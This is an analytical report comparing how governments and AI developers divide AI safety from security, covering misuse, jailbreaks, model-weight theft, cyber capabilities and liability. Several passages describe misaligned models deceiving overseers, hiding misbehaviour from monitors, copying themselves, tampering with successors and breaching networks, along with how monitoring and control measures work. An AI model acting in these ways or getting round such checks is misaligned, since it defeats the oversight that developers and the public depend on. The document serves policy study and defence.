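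The proposal borrows its scale from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in American laboratories. Both rank material by how dangerous it is, rather than by why it might get out. This suits AI, since the cause of a failure may be unclear at first. But biosafety levels mainly cover precautions against accidental infection, and separate federal rules protect the most dangerous pathogens from theft. An AI scale would also need separate rules, since a model that is very good at hacking and a model that resists shutdown may be equally dangerous but need different safeguards. The proposal does not specify whether a model would get one overall level or a level for each hazard.

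The proposal covers ordinary malfunctions only in its section on defence. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to meet safety and reliability standards, and contractors could face penalties if they knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs. The proposal would not extend these protections to a hospital that bought the same model.

### China's inherent and applied risks

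China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorts risks by where they arise. Experts drew up version 2.0, published in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The official English title uses "safety" for *anquan*, a Chinese word that can mean safety or security. The framework is guidance, and binding duties come from other rules, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

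Inherent risks come from the technology's own models and data, and from the systems around them. They include biased or invented answers and decisions that nobody can explain. They also include poisoned training data, inputs designed to deceive a model, and the theft or alteration of its parameters. The triage assistant's blind spot and the intruder's sabotage would both be inherent risks, because each reveals or exploits a weakness in the assistant.

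Application risks come from how people use the technology. The framework puts most malicious use in this category, including AI that helps criminals, automates cyberattacks or spreads knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The category covers the fraudster whose chatbot writes convincing letters to pensioners, even though the chatbot works perfectly. It also covers some accidents, such as the failure of an AI system that a power company relies on.

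Version 2.0 adds a third category for the wider consequences of using AI, such as lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots, and damage to research ethics. Many of these are structural risks, meaning harms that arise from interactions among many people or firms rather than from a single fault or attacker. The category also includes the most extreme form of loss of control, in which a future system gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for power. This is an odd place for it, because a model that deceives its developer during testing has not yet affected society, and the developer would look for the cause in the model itself. Elsewhere, the framework makes preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

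The distinction between inherent and application risks helps decide who should act. A developer can usually do more about a weakness in a model, and a hospital or power company can do more about how it uses one. But the distinction does not separate accidents from attacks, because both main categories include the two. Zhao's complaint about Chinese engineering reviews applies here too. A reviewer who reads that a risk is "inherent" still has to work out whether it needs a threat model.

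The framework also proposes grading risks by an AI system's setting, its capability and how widely people use it. Neither these grades nor the hazard levels in the American proposal depend on anyone's intent, but only these grades could give a high rating to a fairly simple system in a sensitive setting, such as the triage assistant.

The table below shows where each jurisdiction places four kinds of harm, with the EU's Code of Practice for comparison.

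| Jurisdiction | Accidents | Misuse | Theft of weights | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **EU** (Code of Practice) | Safety, if large enough to be a systemic risk | Safety | Security | A specified systemic risk; safety measures, plus security measures against models that copy themselves |
| **United Kingdom** | Mostly outside the AI Security Institute; bias expressly so | AI Security Institute, as national security and crime | Mainly the National Cyber Security Centre, as cyber security | AI Security Institute, as a security risk from the models themselves |
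| **United States, federal** | "Safe" in NIST's framework; bias under fairness | CAISI, as national security; also in the White House Accord | "Secure and resilient" in NIST's framework | Largely "safe" in NIST's framework; alignment controls in the White House Accord |
| **California and New York** | Ordinary mistakes fall outside, even if many people die | Catastrophic risk, mainly for help with weapons | "Critical safety incident", once someone is killed or injured | Catastrophic risk and "critical safety incident" |
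| **China** (framework 2.0) | Inherent or application risk, depending on the source | Mostly application risk | Inherent risk | Mainly a wider consequence of using AI |

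## How do AI developers divide the two in their own risk policies?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy on severe risks from their own models. All three distinguish defences against malicious users from defences against a misaligned model, and treat the theft of model weights as a separate security problem. The policies give little space to ordinary malfunctions because their subject is catastrophes.

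### Google DeepMind and the model as adversary

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. In the paper, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that performs a wide range of non-physical tasks at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

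The paper sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, such as a hacker who gets an AI to help attack critical infrastructure against its developer's wishes. In misalignment the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving answers that it knows are wrong but that its human overseers cannot fault. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks involve harm that correcting any one person, organisation or AI system would not have prevented.

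Lin and colleagues' intent test is based only on whether a person meant harm, so it groups misaligned models with accidents. DeepMind also considers whether the model means harm, so it plans for misalignment much as it would for an attack. It still treats misuse and misalignment as separate risks because stopping a hostile person takes different measures from stopping a hostile AI.

DeepMind's definition of misalignment depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. It covers an "instinctive" bias that a model has learned, and harm that the model doesn't try to hide. The triage assistant that underrates heart attacks in women is probably making a mistake, since its training left it unable to know better. But if it had learned the pattern and also learned to discount it, it might count as misaligned under DeepMind's definition. The hospital would struggle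 to tell which had happened.

Shah and colleagues do not claim that the four areas are separate or that they cover every risk. For example, they would use the defences against both misuse and misalignment if a misaligned model recruited a criminal to help copy its weights.

To prevent misuse, DeepMind first works out how someone could cause severe harm with a model, then tests whether the model has the abilities this would require. If it does, DeepMind adds two main kinds of safeguards. Deployment mitigations keep people from reaching a dangerous ability through the ordinary product. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, and limiting access to vetted users. Security mitigations keep people from stealing the model, partly by reducing the number of employees who can access the weights on their own. Removing the dangerous ability would be ideal, but Shah and colleagues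 say this has proved technically hard to do and may impair legitimate uses.

Red-teamers then try to defeat the safeguards. Since a real attacker may put in far more effort, Shah and colleagues suggest giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version to attack. If the testers still fail, that is stronger evidence that an outsider would fail too.

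DeepMind has two lines of defence against misalignment. It first tries to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful aims. This depends on judging the model's work correctly, which gets harder as models become more capable than the people checking them, so DeepMind plans to use AI to help with the checking. For the second line of defence, DeepMind assumes that this training has failed and treats the model as an untrusted insider, an idea from computer security, by restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues warn against using the monitor's verdicts to train the model, because it might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

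They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on AI mistakes. They set structural risks aside because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that no developer can create alone.

The argument about mistakes depends on how high DeepMind sets its threshold for severe harm, as Shah and colleagues partly acknowledge. A flaw that killed a few dozen heart patients would fall far below that threshold. Still, the paper lists four measures against mistakes, and two would suit the hospital well: introducing the assistant in stages, and having a separate program check that its actions are safe.

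### Anthropic's two standards

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain capability. By October 2024, ASL-3 consisted of a deployment standard and a security standard, and reaching a capability threshold could trigger either or both.

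The deployment standard was about misuse. In its update log, Anthropic (2026) describes four planned layers of defence:

- access controls matched to the type of customer
- classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers as they are written
- slower, more thorough monitoring afterwards
- a procedure for finding and fixing new jailbreaks

Anthropic's security standard dealt with the theft of model weights. The company planned to require staff to get a colleague's approval for temporary access to the weights, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. The EU's Code of Practice later separated safety from security in much the same way.

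In May 2025 Anthropic activated both standards and narrowed the security one. The revised standard no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights.

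This is a reasonable way to decide where to spend effort, but it seems to underrate the possibility that an employee steals the weights and publishes them. That would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not recall the copies, whereas it can patch a jailbreak.

Misalignment remained mostly a future concern. In a report on its models as of summer 2025, Anthropic wrote that its risk policy had so far taken effect mainly to address human misuse. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned aims. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but it found that increasingly hard to be sure of and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

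### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) says that three problems had undermined the old design. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, some of the protections needed at higher levels were more than any one company could provide alone. RAND had said in its report on securing model weights that its highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, was "currently not possible".

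Anthropic also argues that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It drops the earlier implication that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Instead, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report.

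The new policy also divides risks differently, with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that automates research. Misalignment now has its own threshold, which applies first to models used heavily inside AI companies, where they could tamper with their successors. For weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make one argument covering both what people can do through its products and what they could do with stolen weights. As long as the argument covers both, it no longer matters much whether a measure counts as deployment or security.

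At the policy's threshold for automated research, a developer should show that outside users, spies, its own employees and its models are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even the chief executive should not be able to get round the controls. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

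One way to reach this threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so models advance by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic has revised version 3 four times. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. In May it refined the threshold for novel weapons. In July, with version 3.4, it specified that steady or slowing progress would not count as crossing the research threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.4 was still current on 2 December.

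On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a document dated a day earlier said Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. The two statements are compatible, but they leave unclear whether Anthropic must get an outside review. That duty applies when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and a finding about the company's overall pace does not identify any such model.

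### OpenAI's three sets of safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has separate appendices on safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model, and security controls. OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical", and has a standard for each kind of protection that applies once a model reaches High.

OpenAI's misuse standard calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its misalignment standard uses the same phrase for the risk that a model gets round human control and does severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls these standards very vague because they leave open how much assurance would be enough. It also says that outsiders cannot judge the level of security from OpenAI's general principles. In practice, much depends on OpenAI's internal Safety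 Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews a report on the safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model.

OpenAI divides the subject differently for regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has risk tiers for the four risks that the EU's Code specifies. Like the Code, it covers safety mitigations and security in separate sections. A comparison between OpenAI and another developer therefore depends on which of OpenAI's two documents the reader uses.

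Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. One of the company's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not published a replacement by early December.

OpenAI has already begun monitoring Astra for misalignment and risky actions whenever the model works as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and a warning triggers what OpenAI calls a "security response". This monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The framework has separate headings for misaligned models and for security, but the people who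 respond to an alarm may have to deal with both.

### One dangerous capability under three policies

If tests showed that a new model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, the three companies would respond similarly, but some describe their duties more precisely than others.

| Developer | What triggers the measures | Against misuse | Against theft of the weights |
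| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Tests find the dangerous capability | Refusal training, monitoring, access for vetted users | Stronger protection for the weights, with fewer people able to reach them alone |
| Anthropic | The model gives significant help to people with basic technical training | Classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, rewards for finding jailbreaks | The existing ASL-3 security controls |
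| OpenAI | The model reaches "High" in biology | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Security controls that meet the High standard |

Anthropic's commitment on classifiers is the easiest to check, because an evaluator could compare the new classifiers with the old ones, but it sets only a minimum. Shah and colleagues write that red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but admit that researchers cannot yet convert this into an overall level of risk. An evaluator could therefore confirm that Anthropic had kept its commitment, but not that the commitment was enough.

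The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations would widen if a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon. For such a model, Anthropic recommends protection that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, which would probably mean the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself commits to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advising policymakers on the most worrying threats. Its earlier policy presented stronger security as something Anthropic would provide itself.

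A policy can also fail through an oversight. According to a security specialist's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Safeguards against criminals therefore need routine checks.

Anthropic's red-teaming has improved. The company aimed to find jailbreaks in these classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal in October 2026, three months early, after Anthropic itself compared an automated system with the results of programmes run between April and September.

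### METR examines a claim of low risk

The biological example mostly concerns malicious people. A developer needs other evidence to argue that a model is not itself dangerous. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's evidence for this.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other measures would prevent a catastrophe. These measures include reviewing code, running models in sandboxes and protecting the weights, so this safety claim depends partly on security. Another claim covers misalignment that someone engineers deliberately,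 which would begin as an attack.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, up from "very low" in its previous report. In October, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

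They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen examples, which Anthropic left out of the public version, suggesting that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

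They agree because they judge that the system cannot do the harm. Shah and colleagues call this kind of argument an "inability" case when they discuss misuse. It gets weaker as models become more capable, whereas good monitoring could still protect people from a stronger model.

There are signs that it may not hold for long. In November, METR published a second review, for which Anthropic gave it extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If AI is speeding up its own development, developers have less time to replace arguments about what models cannot do with evidence about how they behave.

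### Are voluntary policies worth having?

Anthropic argues that voluntary policies change what companies do before any law requires it. It says its own policy pushed it to build better classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such documents. A company can also revise its policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic revised its own four times in less than five months.

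That flexibility also makes the promises less reliable. Williams and Freund assessed the February rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which they wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but which gives their own views. They worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

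Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive as they studied the new version. The old commitment had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not match them, and Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave a promise in place that it would not follow. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only internally. Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place.

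METR's October review supports both sides of that assessment. Without a Risk Report from Anthropic, METR would have had no detailed argument to criticise. But Anthropic set the terms of access and was not obliged to act on the criticism.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even when the policy promised one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The danger of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether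 it is willing, or required, to hold the model back. Anthropic is holding its models back voluntarily for now, and can end the pause whenever it chooses.

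## Is deliberate misuse a safety problem or a security problem?

Deliberate misuse is both, because stopping it takes both kinds of work. Training a model to refuse harmful requests protects people outside the system, which makes it safety work on Qi and colleagues' definition. Stopping somebody from defeating that training, or from copying the model and stripping the training out, is security work. (The EU's Code of Practice puts refusals and their resistance to jailbreaks together under safety.)

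Suppose the extortionist wants an AI system to help him break into the hospital's network. He might ask a chatbot and find that it helps. If it refuses, he might jailbreak it. Or he might avoid the developer's safeguards by running a model on his own computers, with weights he has either stolen or downloaded from a developer that published them.

| How he gets help | What can stop or limit him | Who can apply it |
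| --- | --- | --- |
| He asks, and the model helps | Trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, checks on who the customer is | The developer, and companies that build the model into their own products |
| He jailbreaks the model first | Safeguards that hold up under attack, monitoring, closing his account, fixing the jailbreak | Mainly the developer |
| He steals the weights | Encryption and strict limits on access before the theft; very little afterwards | The developer and whoever runs its data centres |
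| He downloads published weights | Testing the model before publication, removing dangerous material from its training data, or not publishing it | The developer, until it publishes |

As long as the extortionist uses the developer's own service, every request passes through computers the developer controls, so the developer can look for suspicious patterns, ban him, and fix a jailbreak for all its customers at once. The developer loses these powers when he has the model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute's study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access to the model. Trained refusals remain in the downloaded copy, but people with the weights can often remove them easily. A company that hosts published models for paying customers could still monitor those customers, but the extortionist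 can avoid this by using his own hardware.

Protecting model weights from theft is ordinary computer security applied to an unusually valuable file. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends using several layers of controls, so that one failure does not expose everything, and giving each person or program only the access it needs.

The table omits the hospital's own defences because they help in every case it lists. If the hospital's network is hard to break into, it matters less where the extortionist got his help.

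### Refusals, and attacks on refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by collecting a large set of prohibited requests, often written by red-teamers, and training the model until it rarely answers them. Qi and colleagues classify the ability to reject such requests as part of alignment, one of the qualities that make a system safe to use. The training makes harmful answers less likely for requests that resemble the collected ones, but it does much less to stop someone who is looking for a request the collection missed.

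Qi and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a security matter because refusing certain requests is one of a chatbot's intended functions, and a jailbreak breaches the system's integrity by defeating it. Developers therefore have to ask both whether the model refuses and whether it keeps refusing under attack.

Qi and colleagues argue that researchers can study attacks on guardrails and defences against them as a "self-contained security game", without first settling how much damage a particular answer would do. Some critics call jailbreaks harmless because a tricked chatbot's bomb-making instructions are useless, and Qi and colleagues concede that the hazard from the models of 2024 was moderate. But a flaw in the guardrails is worth knowing about even if the answers it lets through today are harmless.

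This is a good reason to study jailbreaks early, but it doesn't help a developer decide which ones to fix first. If any broken guardrail is a security failure, tricking a chatbot into swearing is as much a failure as tricking it into attacking a hospital. Security teams normally rank software flaws by the damage they could cause. To rank jailbreaks the same way, a team has to ask the critics' question about how useful the chatbot's answers are.

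The critics' premise has become much weaker for hacking. Few people can safely check whether bomb instructions work, but someone who asks a model for a program can run it, see that it fails and ask for another. An AI agent can do the checking itself. A poor first answer is therefore much less of an obstacle for a hacker.

Whether a company labels jailbreaks a safety or a security problem also affects the people who find them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies often exclude jailbreaks from their standard channels for reporting security flaws. Those channels may promise not to punish researchers who report flaws responsibly, but it is unclear whether the promise covers jailbreaks. Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the company's usage policy, and confidentiality agreements may stop researchers from publishing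 what they find. Both authors have an interest in the matter, since Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has faced these difficulties personally. But their complaint is consistent with an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues, who searched one of Meta's 2023 technical reports on its language models. They found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of the five referred to attacks on the models.

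Developers have since put more work into making models resist attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it trained the new model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The second measure requires information about the user in addition to the wording of the request.

### Why hacking is the hardest case

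The hospital's security staff and the extortionist may make the same request of a chatbot, to find the flaws in a piece of software, though only the staff want to fix them. A model that refuses both leaves the hospital with flaws it doesn't know about, while one that helps both may give the extortionist a way to break in. Some developers have responded by restricting who can make such requests.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasons. The model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other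 developers, perhaps less careful ones, to reach the same level soon, and its own safeguards were not yet ready to block the model's most dangerous answers.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October it moved to three tiers of access for security professionals who pass its checks, and it blocks fewer of their requests than it does for ordinary customers.

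*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American policy institute IAPS, calls this arrangement differential access. It guards against misuse without requiring the model to judge anyone's intentions, but it disadvantages defenders who are not on the list. A small hospital, for example, gains nothing from Glasswing until a partner fixes a program the hospital uses and the hospital installs the fix.

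### How large was the leap?

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as extraordinary, and sceptics said it was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished the skill of discovering flaws from that of developing exploits, which means turning known flaws into working attacks.

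The evidence on exploits supported Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had considered equal to Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead of that trend. Some of the confusion came from tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

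The evidence on discovery was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws given the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. That would still save defenders a lot of work, because people have to check every alarm.

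The skill that improved most clearly, building working exploits, is one that attackers need more than defenders do, which matters for decisions about access. Defenders can often fix a flaw without building a full attack on it, although a working exploit helps them confirm that the flaw is real.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models have since broken into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run, without human help, although its designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a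 setup error gave the model a head start.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results approximate what someone could do with GPT-6.2 Astra after stealing its weights or defeating all its cyber safeguards. They do not show what an ordinary customer could do, but they show how much now depends on protecting the weights and the safeguards.

### The models anyone can download

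Restricting access to a model delays misuse only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one. In July, AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for downloadable models released between January and September 2025. The downloadable models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers. A long run on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the older Claude models that AISI used for comparison.

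The gap varies with the model and the test. That same month, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Moonshot published the weights of the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the institute's hardest one. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful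 attack cost about $42.

Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview. So on these tests, Anthropic's decision in April gave defenders about seven months before anyone could download a model of similar ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls such a period a "defender's window". Whether seven months is long enough depends on how quickly people find flaws, fix them and install the fixes.

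### Should developers restrict access?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues for strong safeguards. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, its director of global biological policy, discusses a September 2026 report by Anthropic on attempts to misuse its models. He is encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts, improved its defences, and passed information to the authorities where appropriate. Stiefel writes about biology and calls for safeguards and monitoring to keep pace with the technology, but he does not ask developers to restrict access.

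Anthropic could do all this because the people were using its service. Nobody would have noticed if they had been running a downloaded model at home. There may still be other chances to stop a biological attack, because the attacker needs materials and laboratory skill, whereas a hacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. The case for safeguards against hacking is therefore weaker once a comparable model is free to download, but it remains strong for the most capable closed models, which have no downloadable equivalent yet.

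Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, wants developers to make their best closed models widely available, monitor their use, and respond quickly to abuse. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation without AI, so defenders have more to gain from it. Attackers also have little reason to use a closed model, where the developer may be watching, when open models are only months behind.

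Downloadable models support Saxe's claim that restriction cannot last, but a delay can still help. If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in May and fixes it in June, somebody who downloads a capable model in November can't use that flaw. Stiefel also describes cases of people trying to misuse closed models. A tool that adds little for a skilled team may add a great deal for an extortionist who has never had such a team. Saxe's observation that AI had not yet caused a crisis in cybersecurity dates from 1 July, before the Astra models were tested.

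Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger models. Saxe worries that much of the software in democracies could come to depend on models under the indirect control of the Chinese government, and that these models would run commands on important servers. Saxe accepts that publishing would help some attackers, but considers this the smaller risk. Publishing also gives up the monitoring that makes Saxe's plan for closed models attractive. How much that matters depends on how capable the model is. Publishing one no better at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro would add little to what attackers already have, but publishing one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would end the defenders' window immediately.

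The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, puts established cybersecurity practice first. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that the government should disclose the software flaws it discovers rather than keep them secret for spying. Foreign states and criminals have found and used flaws that the National Security Agency had kept secret, and AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw independently. Guariglia also wants the government to shorten the "patch gap", the time between the release of a fix and its installation, and to support programming languages that prevent common memory errors, which cause at least 65% of software vulnerabilities.

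EFF applies the same principle to AI companies. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) want new laws to focus on risks that incidents have already demonstrated, and to stop companies from taking unreasonable risks with the public's security. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) argue that basic precautions would probably have prevented the companies' recent testing breaches.

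Of the three positions, EFF's is the least affected by downloadable models. Once the hospital has installed a fix, attackers can't use the flaw, whether they have Claude, Kimi or no AI at all. But good practice is slow, and Guariglia acknowledges that some systems may be impossible to patch. EFF's position also doesn't settle what a developer should do with a model that can find flaws faster than hospitals can install fixes. In that situation, hospitals need a temporary restriction to give them time to carry out EFF's programme, and the restriction helps only if they do. Saxe's own list of what defenders should do is very close to EFF's, and includes replacing software with known flaws and removing unnecessary access rights.

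### Who is liable when a user defeats the safeguards?

How a user obtained a model's help may affect whether its developer has to pay for any resulting harm. Qi and colleagues call liability for AI in the United States "a murky area". If a company releases a model with no guardrails and the model's failure causes tangible harm, a court could, with caveats, find the company liable. If the company followed best practice and a user bypassed the guardrails to do harm, the court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm.

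A company can also argue that it did not fall short of any standard because the industry has no settled best practice for resisting jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues made that point in 2024, and the argument has probably weakened since. Several developers now use separate filters and outside red-teamers, and testers such as FAR.AI estimate what a jailbreak costs. A lawyer for the hospital could compare the safeguard that failed with what competitors were using at the time.

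If the weights were stolen, the victim would instead have to show that the developer had guarded them carelessly. The legal scholar Selbst, whom Qi and colleagues quote, finds it "unclear what a reasonableness standard should or would look like" for the operational security of AI. The case is harder still if the developer published the weights. A victim could argue that the developer knew people would remove the model's refusals, and the developer could answer that whoever removed them and attacked the hospital was responsible. Qi and colleagues do not address that case.

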